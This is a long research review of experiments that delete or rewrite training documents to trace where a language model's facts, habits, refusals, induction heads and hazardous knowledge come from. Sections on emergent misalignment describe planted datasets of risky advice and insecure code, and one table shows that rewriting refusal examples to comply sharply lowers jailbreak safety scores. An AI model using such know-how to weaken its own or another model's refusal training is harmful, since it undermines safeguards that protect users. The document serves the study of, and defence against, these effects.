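Deleting every annotated proponent reduced the number of correct answers from about 43 out of 50 to about 38 or 39. Deleting the documents that the best version of EK-FAC selected reduced it to about 20, although they included only 28% of the annotated proponents. The models still answered two fifths of the questions after this deletion, even though mT5-small could answer none of them before fine-tuning.

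The BM25 and annotation rows are less certain than the others because Yu and colleagues reused earlier runs for them, with three seeds at the largest budget and one or two at the smaller ones. With three seeds, the annotated proponents' drop of 9 ± 3 has a 95% interval from about −4 to 22, and BM25's 15 ± 5 has one from about −7 to 37. The experiment therefore can't show which of these two sets does more damage when removed, or whether the gradient product's 22 is really larger than BM25's 15. EK-FAC's 46 ± 3 comes from eight seeds and has an interval from about 39 to 53, so its lead over the annotated proponents is secure for these 50 facts. The intervals don't cover how the figures might change with a different 50 facts.

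The study has no random-removal control either, but accuracy on facts from other relations is a partial substitute. Of the 8,437 newly learned facts, 2,590 belong to relations that none of the 50 facts share, and no removal set changed accuracy on these 2,590 by more than 4 points. Deleting 0.7% of the examples at random would probably do little harm too, especially since the number of training steps stayed the same.

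### Why the published version of TRAK did so much worse

TRAK in its published form caused a drop of 8 points here, compared with 34 in the original experiment. Part of the difference comes from the stricter baseline. Yu and colleagues also deleted fewer examples, ignored tokens that only mark the format of an answer, and computed TRAK's scores from one model instead of averaging over ten. The averaging may matter most. On a two-class image task, Park and colleagues found that TRAK had an LDS of 0.096 with one model but about 0.5 with 100. Since several things changed at once, we can't tell from these two experiments how much each contributed.

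Its drop also stayed about the same as the budget grew. Deleting another 9,500 examples after the first 2,000 did not measurably increase it, so the lower part of the ranking apparently contained little that mattered to these facts. With log-odds, by contrast, the drop rose from 13 to 28 to 40.

The two versions of TRAK differ only in the weight of 1 minus the average token probability, which the log-odds version leaves out. The weight helped in the original paper, where removing it lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.391 on the two-class image task. But on FTRACE-TREx, the version without it picked documents whose deletion did 32 points more damage. A setting that predicts the effects of random removals well for an image classifier can therefore be a poor choice for finding the documents that a language model's facts depend on.

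Encouragingly, the removal sets worked across seeds. Yu and colleagues computed every influence score on a single model and then retrained with eight other seeds. By contrast, Lee and colleagues had found that MAGIC's rankings of individual blocks hardly carried over to a new seed. A set of thousands of examples may be more reliable because errors about individual examples partly cancel out.

### Why facts survive the deletion of their statements

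A model may work out an answer that no remaining document states. Park and colleagues suggest that a model could combine two facts, such as "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", to say which country has the largest pyramid. Neither sentence would count as an annotated proponent. The model could also learn a pattern of wording. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it call someone from Korea "Korean".

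The retraining results support the idea that patterns matter. Yu and colleagues found that some of the examples ranked highest under log-odds teach the typical form of an answer for a whole relation. Deleting them lowered accuracy on other facts in the same relations by 8 to 15 points, but hardly affected accuracy on facts in unrelated relations. If the examples had taught only the 50 chosen facts, accuracy on other facts in the same relations should not have dropped.

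Another possible explanation is that the automatic labels missed some statements of the facts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may exist but doubt that they explain the whole result, because removing the documents TRAK selected did so much more damage.

The newer figures strengthen this doubt. Removing EK-FAC's most damaging set left 72% of the annotated proponents in the corpus, yet the retrained models still lost about half the facts they would otherwise have known. Missing labels could explain this only if the set also contained many unlabelled statements of those facts, which someone could check by reading it.

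A model may also retain a fact because it partly learned it in pretraining, which removing fine-tuning documents can't undo. mT5-small got all 50 facts wrong before fine-tuning, but it may already have partly learned some of them. For example, if it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.30 as Marie Curie's birthplace and "Warsaw" 0.25, it would answer incorrectly, but fine-tuning on examples about other Polish scientists could raise the probability of "Warsaw" slightly and make it the top answer.

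The available results can't distinguish this explanation from the use of patterns, because both predict that a model will answer correctly without the annotated proponents. Yu and colleagues could have distinguished them with the invented facts in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, but they ran the deletion test only on FTRACE-TREx.

### Better attribution or broader damage?

If the aim is to explain why a model gives an answer, the attributed documents should include examples that teach a relation's general pattern. In that case, the large drops after removing the documents identified by EK-FAC and the corrected TRAK are evidence of better attribution.

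The drop on the 50 facts is also too large to come only from damage to whole relations. Subtracting the drop on other facts in the same relations roughly allows for that damage, and leaves about 32 points for the best version of EK-FAC, 28 for TRAK with log-odds, 13 for BM25 and 8 for the annotated proponents. The influence methods are still well ahead, but the subtraction may be too generous to them. Yu and colleagues chose the 50 facts partly because the model had already learned them halfway through training, but did not filter the neighbouring facts this way. The controls therefore probably answered fewer of the neighbours correctly, so a 14-point loss on the neighbours would be a larger share of their correct answers than the same loss on the 50 facts.

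The deletions look much less precise when measured in numbers of facts. A drop of 46 points on the 50 facts is 23 facts, while a drop of 13.9 points on the 5,797 other newly learned facts in the same relations is about 800. Deleting the annotated proponents made the model lose about 5 of the 50 facts and perhaps 60 others, although with so few seeds most of the 60 could be noise.

Combining the removal sets for all 50 facts may exaggerate the harm to neighbouring facts, because facts that share a relation each add more of that relation's typical examples to the combined set. Deleting only one fact's top 230 examples, its share of the largest budget, might leave its neighbours largely intact. It might also harm the fact itself less, since the relation's pattern would survive.

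How much this matters depends on why the documents were removed. Someone who wants a model to forget one person's private details would not want to lose hundreds of unrelated facts and still have a 40% chance that the model answers correctly. A developer trying to prevent a whole category of answers might accept the loss of those other facts or even want it.

### Deleting facts from a pretraining corpus

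Starting from an untrained model rules out knowledge left over from earlier training. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on C4. They had already found that models answer trivia questions more accurately when more training documents are relevant to the question, and they retrained to test whether those documents caused the higher accuracy.

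A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the main subject of the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", any document that mentions Dante and Florence qualifies. An entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, identified the mentions, so a document could count even if it called the poet "Alighieri".

Kandpal and colleagues grouped trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset by how many relevant documents each had in C4. The first group had 1 to 10, the next 10 to 100, and so on. They sampled 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the remaining documents, each for a single pass through the data.

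The model retrained without the relevant documents did much worse than the model trained on all of C4 on questions that originally had many such documents. The two models performed about equally on questions that had few. The second result is weak evidence about where the model learns rare facts, because the model trained on all of C4 also did badly on those questions and had little accuracy to lose. A fairer test would use only rare-fact questions that the full-data model could answer.

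The model retrained on the reduced corpus also trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that this made it slightly worse overall, and they tried to account for this by examining only the questions whose documents they had deleted. But a generally weaker model would also do worse on those questions, particularly the ones the original model answered most accurately. They could have measured this effect by training a third model on a random 70% of C4. If the general loss was slight, though, it can't explain most of a large drop.

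The deletion also removed many documents that contained nothing relevant to the questions. To check their matching, Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen matched document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some relevant information, and the remaining 40% contained none. For example, a document may mention both Dante and Florence but be about something else. The check gave every question equal weight, but questions with huge numbers of matched documents supplied most of the deleted text, so the share of relevant documents across the whole deleted 30% could be higher or lower.

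The experiment therefore shows that a model needs text about the two entities to answer common questions about them, but not that it needs sentences stating the fact. Deleting every document that mentions both names also removes many of the hints from which a model could guess the answer. That may be why accuracy fell much more here than when Yu and colleagues deleted only the annotated proponents, although the lack of earlier pretraining and the much larger deletion could also explain the difference.

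### Editing a short stretch of pretraining

Another way to save compute is to train briefly from a checkpoint. Jiao and colleagues do this in the part of DATE-LM that compares ways of choosing pretraining data, where each test takes 200 training steps.

*Rewriting History* uses the same idea to test which documents teach a model a fact. It requires a model whose developers have released its intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of its training data, such as OLMo 2. The procedure has four steps:

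1. Find the facts that the model first answers correctly at a particular checkpoint and still answers correctly at every later checkpoint tested.
2. Search the data between that checkpoint and the one before it for documents that match those facts.
3. Replace these documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training, leaving everything else in order.
4. Return to the earlier checkpoint, restore the state of the optimizer and train on the edited data.

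Replacing documents avoids one problem with the C4 experiment, because the model still trains for the same number of steps. The researchers edited stretches of 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 steps for the 7-billion-parameter one, all within the first 3,150 steps.

They first tested simple facts, such as which country a place is in, by having the model choose from a list of possible answers. When they replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, accuracy fell but remained 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. When they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was 17% to 44% of the documents, the model stopped learning the facts during that stretch of training.

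Documents that mention only one of the two names evidently contribute a lot. They may teach the model what kind of thing each name refers to, or supply half of an inference. The edits hardly changed accuracy on the other facts in the test, so a general decline in the model can't explain the result. On FTRACE-TREx, the model did get worse at neighbouring facts, but the comparison groups differ because the group here contained all the remaining facts, including many the model may not have known.

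A reverse experiment moved documents that mentioned both names from the next stretch of training into the current one. The model then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. In the original run, it had learned every one by the next checkpoint, so something else in the later data must have helped.

### Keyword search on harder questions

Exam questions often have no obvious pair of names to search for, so the researchers used BM25 and an embedding search called Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) to find matching documents. They replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question, which came to between 3.5% and 21.3% of the documents in the stretch. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and two science tests, OpenBookQA and SciQ. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on questions the model had just learned to answer.

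| Model and test | Original data | BM25's documents replaced | DPR's documents replaced | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 billion, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
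| 7 billion, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

If the matching documents were the only source of the answers, replacing them should have reduced accuracy to the level in the last column. Replacing BM25's documents caused between 22% and 66% of that drop. It lowered accuracy more than replacing DPR's documents in all six cases, although with three runs the smaller differences could be noise. The experiment didn't include an influence method, so it can't show whether one would have found more of the sources.

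The researchers found that the documents BM25 matched to SciQ questions often lacked the information needed to answer them, even though removing these documents caused large drops in accuracy. The experiment replaced a thousand documents per question with the least relevant ones available, which removed a great deal of general science text. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the model learning less about science as a whole.

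The column for the original data covers models retrained from the same checkpoint, on the same documents in the same order. They answered only 78% to 90% of the questions correctly, although the model had answered all of them correctly in its original run. The researchers attribute this to small numerical differences that arise when training is spread across many processors. The shortfall is similar to the one Yu and colleagues measured with new seeds, so a removal test needs a no-removal control even when it repeats the original training run in every other respect.

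The recipe can show that some documents helped a model learn a fact at a particular point in training, but not whether the finished model would have known the fact without them. The model has already trained on the documents before the edited stretch, and later documents may state the fact again. A model that misses a fact at step 2,000 because of the edits could still learn it by step 3,000. The researchers suggest that earlier documents may explain some of the accuracy that remained. They could test this by extending the edits back to the start of pretraining, but they judged that this would take too much compute.

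## Does a model lose a broad behaviour or skill when its attributed documents are removed?

A model usually keeps the general habits of an AI assistant, such as presenting both sides of an argument, when researchers retrain it without the fine-tuning documents credited with producing those habits. Deleting random documents has about the same effect. Targeted deletion is much better at removing a behaviour that comes from one identifiable part of the data and that the model didn't have before fine-tuning.

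### Seven habits of a fine-tuned model

Rosser and Lee tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Ai2's OLMo 3. They started with the model after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and written-out reasoning. Ai2 then fine-tunes this model into an assistant. To make fine-tuning quick enough to repeat many times, Rosser and Lee used 1% of Ai2's fine-tuning data, about 25,000 documents, and trained only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. This method keeps the original parameters fixed and adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers.

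They looked for behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning and chose seven:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

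For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked the documents with a probe, a language-model judge, EK-FAC influence functions and a comparison of activations. The comparison measures how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, and ranks documents higher if their activations shift in the same direction. They deleted the top 10% of each ranking, retrained from the mid-trained model and compared the result with a random deletion of the same size. They repeated the experiment with the top 25%.

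Targeted deletion of 10% generally did no better than random deletion, and often did worse, for every behaviour except refusal. Deleting 25% didn't remove much of the other behaviours either. For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also deleted the judge's highest-ranked documents in successive steps. The habit faded as the data shrank, but just as fast as when they deleted documents at random.

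Deleting the documents that the probe linked to citing ethical frameworks, then retraining, produced a model that cited such frameworks much less. But the model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so the fine-tuning had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant at all. Testing only how often it cited ethical frameworks would have made this failure look like evidence that the probe had found the source of that behaviour.

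Editing the documents didn't remove the behaviour either. Rosser and Lee removed the markers for bold text from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

The experiment could have missed modest effects because each score came from 100 questions. If a behaviour appears in about half the answers, the standard error is 5 percentage points for one model and about 7 for the difference between two. A real advantage of 10 points over random deletion might therefore not show up clearly. But the experiment should have been able to detect a method that removed most of a common behaviour.

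### Could the methods have found a source?

When deleting documents doesn't remove a behaviour, the result is hard to interpret unless the same methods have been shown to work in another case. Rosser and Lee therefore ran a positive control using emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time, while training on the ordinary conversations alone didn't produce the behaviour. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to delete, retrained on the rest, and asked each retrained model eight questions, 100 times each.

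| Documents chosen by | Risky-advice documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 of 12,000 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 2,981 of 6,000 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 of 6,000 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 1,942 of 6,000 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 of 6,000 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 of 6,000 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 0 of 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly passed, but EK-FAC did not. With about 800 answers per model, its 12.15% is within sampling error of the 13.94% from random deletion. EK-FAC deleted slightly more of the risky advice than the comparison of activations did, yet the model retrained after its deletions gave about twice as many misaligned answers. EK-FAC may have left in the most harmful examples, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. In either case, its failure on the seven behaviours is weak evidence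 about those behaviours, and the failures of the judge and the probe are stronger evidence.

However, the control was much easier than the main experiment. Half of its 12,000 documents came from the source, and they differed from the rest in an obvious way. In the main experiment, only about 50 of the 25,000 documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid". A method that can separate the two halves of the control may still be unable to find so few important documents in the larger set.

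The judge's instructions may also have suited the control better. Only the description of the behaviour changed between tests. In every test, the judge had to ignore each document's topic and look for indirect signs of influence, such as deferring to the user or accepting a flawed premise. These are reasonable signs of bad financial advice but have little to do with bold text.

### Training on coding problems alone

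Rosser and Lee next trained adapters on only one category of the fine-tuning data, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared, although bold text and validating feelings were less prominent. A model trained only on programming exercises became more likely to lean liberal and to present both sides of an issue.

The result with coding problems is stronger evidence than the deletions because it doesn't depend on any attribution method. If coding problems are enough to bring out a political lean, then documents about politics aren't necessary for it, and they would have been the wrong set to remove even if every one had been identified.

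Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusal, so Rosser and Lee could test whether adding the credited documents would. They added the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal to the coding problems. The model then refused more often than one retrained on the full sample without the top 10%. Refusal therefore fell when they removed credited documents and rose when they added them. A random quarter of the fine-tuning data would also contain some refusals, so part of the rise might have happened without any ranking.

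### Already present, or spread over all the data?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours that survived. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint signals in nearly every document, or the mid-trained model may already have them as part of one or more assistant personas, which almost any assistant-like training brings out.

Deletion alone can't show whether documents teach a behaviour or bring out a persona. Suppose 25,000 documents contribute equally to the behaviour in either way. Deleting any 2,500 of them then has the same effect, so even a perfect attribution method can do no better than random deletion. Rosser and Lee saw this pattern in the both-sides test, where the two declines matched.

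They looked for the behaviours in the mid-trained model instead. This model often rambles or loses track of the question, which alone could lower its scores. Only 14.5% of its responses scored above zero as usable assistant answers, compared with 49% for their fine-tuned model. When they began the model's reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening in its own reasoning, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. This closed the whole gap for some behaviours, but not for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, which were also the three weakest behaviours after training on coding problems.

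In another test, Rosser and Lee took answers from Ai2's fully fine-tuned model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. Most of the behaviours appeared in both models' continuations. They concluded that, of these behaviours, fine-tuning had taught only refusal and validating feelings.

The persona explanation fits most of the seven behaviours, but it doesn't explain why the model still validated feelings after the attributed documents were removed. If fine-tuning taught that habit, removing the right documents should have weakened it, since so few contain the phrase. Either the attribution methods missed those documents, or the model learned the habit from documents that express sympathy in other words.

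OLMo 3's mid-training data included Tülu 3, an earlier fine-tuning collection that Ai2 reused for the fine-tuning set in this experiment, so the model had already trained on similar text. Rosser and Lee repeated part of the study from a checkpoint taken before mid-training. That checkpoint almost never produced a usable assistant answer and needed four times as much fine-tuning to behave like an assistant, but it then showed mostly the same behaviours.

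Deletion worked somewhat better from this earlier starting point on the two behaviours tested, especially for validating feelings at the 10% budget. This supports the view that earlier training had made some of the behaviours harder to remove. But models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too, so poorer fine-tuning may explain some of the improvement.

### Objections to the experiment

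One criticism in the online discussion of the results was that the title is too broad, because it refers to data filtering in general and the study only covers fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee agreed that their work provides no evidence about filtering pretraining data.

The shortened training is another reason for caution. An adapter has far fewer trainable parameters than the full model, so it may rely more on the model's existing abilities and learn fewer new behaviours. That would make deletion look less effective than it is in full fine-tuning. The 1% sample could instead make deletion look more effective than it would be with the full dataset, which probably contains many more sources for each behaviour. The adapter also produced an unreliable assistant, with only about half of its answers rated above zero for usability, compared with 98% for Ai2's finished model.

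One reader quickly tried to repeat the bold-text test and found that, contrary to the original result, removing bold from a suitable set of documents did reduce its use. The starting model also used bold in 69% of its answers when prompted in a chat format, while Rosser and Lee had measured 29% before fine-tuning and 96% after it. The reader warned that the questions may have differed. This informal check can't overturn the original result, but it suggests that the apparent effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on how researchers prompt the starting model.

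Another reader suggested combining the two explanations: traces of a persona are spread through the text in forms nobody can recognise, and training on them strengthens the whole persona. One author suspected that the signals in a related experiment were subtle but meaningful, so an expert could find them by reading the documents closely. If so, a better reader could find the sources, but methods based on reading the documents will keep failing if the traces are unrecognisable.

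### Removing a planted source of misalignment

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, had more success with four datasets built to cause emergent misalignment. The datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to mathematics problems, and half of the examples in each were harmless. The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for one pass through each dataset, and a language model rated how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were from 0 to 100.

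Because an ordinary influence function starts from one particular answer, it can favour documents that merely share that answer's wording. Kowal and colleagues put a broader target into the formula. They represent a trait by a direction v in the model's activations and measure its strength as

v · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for input x. Concept Influence estimates how much each document changes this quantity. A much simpler version, called the vector filter, gives document d the score v · a(d) and needs no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence.

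On all four datasets, deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the evil score. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. The vector filter was competitive on opinions and medical advice, where the training examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. A probe apparently doesn't detect evil in a wrong calculation step, even if training on many such steps raises the model's evil score.

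Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples had the opposite effect and could make models much more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 1% with the full dataset and about 10% with the selected examples. The other examples had evidently been diluting the influence of the highest-scoring ones. Deleting harmless data could therefore make an unwanted behaviour more common.

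Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. They used the older Qwen2 because Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well before fine-tuning, probably due to extra training before its release. Fine-tuning Qwen2 on all the conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same conversation score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8.

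The lower evil score may come partly from the smaller amount of data and not only from the choice of conversations, since a model trained on 5% of the data would tend to stay closer to its starting point. The conversation score is more informative because it was just as high without the other 95%. This means almost no particular conversation was necessary for the skill, which agrees with what Rosser and Lee found when they trained only on coding problems.

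### Delaying a skill during pretraining

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced the origin of induction heads, parts of a language model that form during pretraining and help it continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B and later contains A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Researchers have long suspected that these heads support in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts.

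Chen, Luo and Pan used four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, small enough to retrain. The method computes influence only over the parameters of one head and replaces the usual query loss with a measure of how well the head performs its function. They applied it to the stretch of training in which the heads normally appear. They then repeated that stretch but blocked the gradients of the most influential sequences, at most 10% of the total, so that this text passed through the model without changing its parameters. In other runs, they trained on the influential sequences more than once.

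Blocking these sequences suppressed or delayed the heads, and repeating them made the heads appear sooner. Blocking the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. Many of the most influential sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and meaningless strings of characters. A person choosing documents by topic would probably not have selected them.

Slowing the development of the induction heads weakened in-context learning, and speeding up their development strengthened it. Chen, Luo and Pan measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50, so a more negative number means the model gains more from the earlier text. They take the result as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that something else in the selected data could affect both.

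Deleting the data affected how quickly the skill appeared, but the models didn't lose it permanently. With further training, the head scores reached similar levels whether the researchers had removed sequences or repeated them. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the sequences in the stretch. Useful sequences were spread evenly through the corpus, and those from other periods of training worked as substitutes.

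The apparent importance of the selected sequences therefore depends on when researchers measure the skill. This limitation also applies to *Rewriting History* and *MathaMAGICal*, which use short stretches of training.

Results from smaller models also suggest that a general ability rarely depends on a small group of examples. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) examined how networks learn concepts in their hidden layers and found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept.

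### Social reasoning and the limits of a topic

In the social-reasoning experiment described earlier, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, 2026) used unlearning instead of retraining. Unlearning is an imperfect substitute, but it can test whether the attributed documents matter more to a finished model than similar documents do.

They sampled 5.7 million documents from OLMo 3's pretraining data and sorted them into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They used TrackStar to score the documents for four tests: SocialIQA, ARC-Challenge (which tests scientific reasoning), and the MMLU sections on social science and on science and technology.

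Literature had a positive average influence on SocialIQA but was among the most negative topics for the other three tests. The highest-scoring group for SocialIQA was literature in customer-support format, an odd combination which suggests that the automatic labels describe the documents only roughly.

Across topics, unlearning the most influential documents lowered SocialIQA scores clearly more than unlearning random documents from the same topic. The evidence was weak for the science and technology questions, where one statistical test found a difference and another did not, and there was no significant difference for the social-science questions. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents typically lowered scores slightly less than unlearning random ones.

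The method therefore worked clearly on one test out of four. Matlin and colleagues suggest that in the other cases a topic-level ranking didn't isolate the documents that matter. Scientific reasoning may also draw on so many similar documents that a few thousand influential ones are no more necessary than the others. Another complication is that the attribution used gradients from an instruction-tuned model for the test questions, but the unlearning changed the base model, which may answer those questions differently.

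### Rewriting the documents instead of deleting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influence functions choose the wrong examples or whether deletion is a poor way to use the right ones. They studied abstention, which is declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3 and used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on abstention.

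They then changed 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from either end of the ranking. In some runs they deleted the examples or doubled their weight. In others they kept each question and replaced its answer with a statement that the model either couldn't answer or was ready to comply. Every run used the same data order.

Deleting or reweighting the examples had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes moving abstention in the wrong direction, and changing 800 or 3,200 examples gave no clearer pattern. Rewriting had much larger effects, which generally grew with the number of examples. OLMo 2 7B abstained on 46.9% of unanswerable questions after ordinary fine-tuning. Rewriting random examples as abstentions raised this to 50.2%, and rewriting the examples that EK-FAC ranked most harmful to abstention raised it to 63.3%.

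Rewriting the examples ranked as most helpful also produced a rise, to 59.7%. This makes sense if influence functions are good at finding questions that concern abstention but less good at predicting the effect of deleting them. Examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve questions without reliable answers. The "harmful" ones often paired such a question with a confident reply, so changing the reply reversed what the example taught.

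Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives safety scores for OLMo 2 7B on two sets of harmful prompts; higher scores mean safer responses.

| Change to 1,600 examples | How they chose the examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | Most helpful to refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
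| Rewritten to comply | Most helpful to refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Most helpful to refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |

Deleting the examples credited with refusal lowered the scores less than deleting random ones did. Rewriting the credited examples to comply lowered them far more, but on WildJailbreak rewriting random examples had almost the same effect. Most of that drop came from adding 1,600 examples of compliance, and it hardly mattered which examples they replaced. The choice mattered more on HarmBench, although random rewriting still caused about half of the drop there. Rewriting the credited examples to refuse made the model worse on XSTest, which checks whether it wrongly refuses harmless requests, and its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

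Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples can be useful to intervene on even when deleting them has little effect. The results support this for abstention. But rewriting the examples replaces them with new training data that push the model in a chosen direction, so it doesn't show that the original examples taught the model the behaviour. This difference may not matter to someone who wants to steer a model, but finding out where a behaviour came from still requires the deletion result, which was close to zero.

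This may also explain why removing the bold markers had so little effect in Rosser and Lee's experiment. The edited documents no longer trained the model to use bold, but they didn't train it to avoid bold either, so if the mid-trained model already had the habit, it could have kept it.

### Why some deletions work

In the clearest successes, the behaviour had a narrow source that someone could describe in advance. The risky financial advice came from one dataset, and the arithmetic skill in *MathaMAGICal* depended on one format of training text. Refusal is similar, because documents where an assistant declines a request are easy to recognise and differ from coding problems. A habit of presenting both sides has no such narrow source, since it can come from a debate, a product comparison or a cautious explanation of a programming choice.

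The starting model matters at least as much. Emergent misalignment was absent before fine-tuning, and refusal didn't appear when Rosser and Lee prompted the mid-trained model to act more like an assistant. By contrast, most of the behaviours that persisted after deletion were already present before fine-tuning. Validating feelings is the main exception, so the starting model can't explain every result. Researchers can check for an existing behaviour without retraining, so it makes sense to do this before running a deletion test on fine-tuning data.

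Whether a behaviour survives depends less on how much data is removed than on how much of the behaviour's source remains. In the financial-advice test, deleting a random half of the documents left about three quarters of the misaligned behaviour, because the remaining data had the same proportion of bad advice. Deleting the same number of documents selected by the judge removed 97% of the bad advice, and the behaviour disappeared.

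For a behaviour that many documents can produce, the required share can be very large. Suppose that n documents are equally able to bring it out and that any m of them are enough. A deletion then has to remove more than

1 − m/n

of them. In the OpenAssistant experiment, 5% of the conversations were enough for the full conversation score. If any 5% would do, a researcher would have to delete more than 95% to see a loss. Deleting 10% or 25%, as Rosser and Lee did, would hardly affect a behaviour like that, however good the ranking was.

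These factors are hard to separate using the existing studies, as the two results on refusal show. Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by deleting 10% of the data, while Luo and colleagues saw no targeted effect from deleting 2.5%. Rosser and Lee's best rankings for refusal came from probes and a language-model judge, whereas Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC, the weakest method in the financial-advice test. Tülu 3 also contains a lot of carefully chosen safety data, so many refusals may have remained after 1,600 deletions. Testing both kinds of ranking on the same data, with several different numbers of deletions, would show whether the method or the number of deleted documents made the difference.

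## What do models pretrained without hazardous documents still know?

Models pretrained without documents on hazardous biology do much worse on tests of the subject, but they still score above chance on some. The researchers used word lists and classifiers to choose documents by topic, and didn't estimate how much any document contributed to a model's answers. Their results therefore show how well a developer can limit what a model learns about a subject by deleting everything that looks relevant, but are only indirect evidence of whether an attribution method can find the sources of a model's answers.

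Choosing documents by attribution could give a very different removal set from a topical filter, since Chang and colleagues found that many of the passages that most influence an answer don't state the fact. A topical filter has a practical advantage because a developer can run it before any model exists, whereas attribution needs a trained model and a set of queries it can already answer.

### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

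Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and finally on 50 billion tokens with more science and worked questions. One model was trained on all the data and the others on filtered versions. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the researchers used a little of the remaining text twice to keep the number of training tokens the same.

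The filter has two stages. In the first, a program checks each document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model extracted from research papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus. This clears about 92% of the web documents with almost no computation. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents scores the rest, and the filter deletes those above a threshold. Building the filter and running both stages on the whole corpus took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

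The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skips the classifier and deletes every document containing two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final phase, compared with about 5% of final-phase documents for the two-stage filter. Long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, so the stricter filter probably removed a larger share of the text than of the documents.

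On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. More than a third of the test set was relevant, whereas relevant documents are much rarer on the web, so most of what the strict filter deleted was presumably harmless. The list may catch less than 98% of relevant documents written in everyday words, because much of the test set was scientific papers or rewritten versions of them.

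### Tests that are harder to guess

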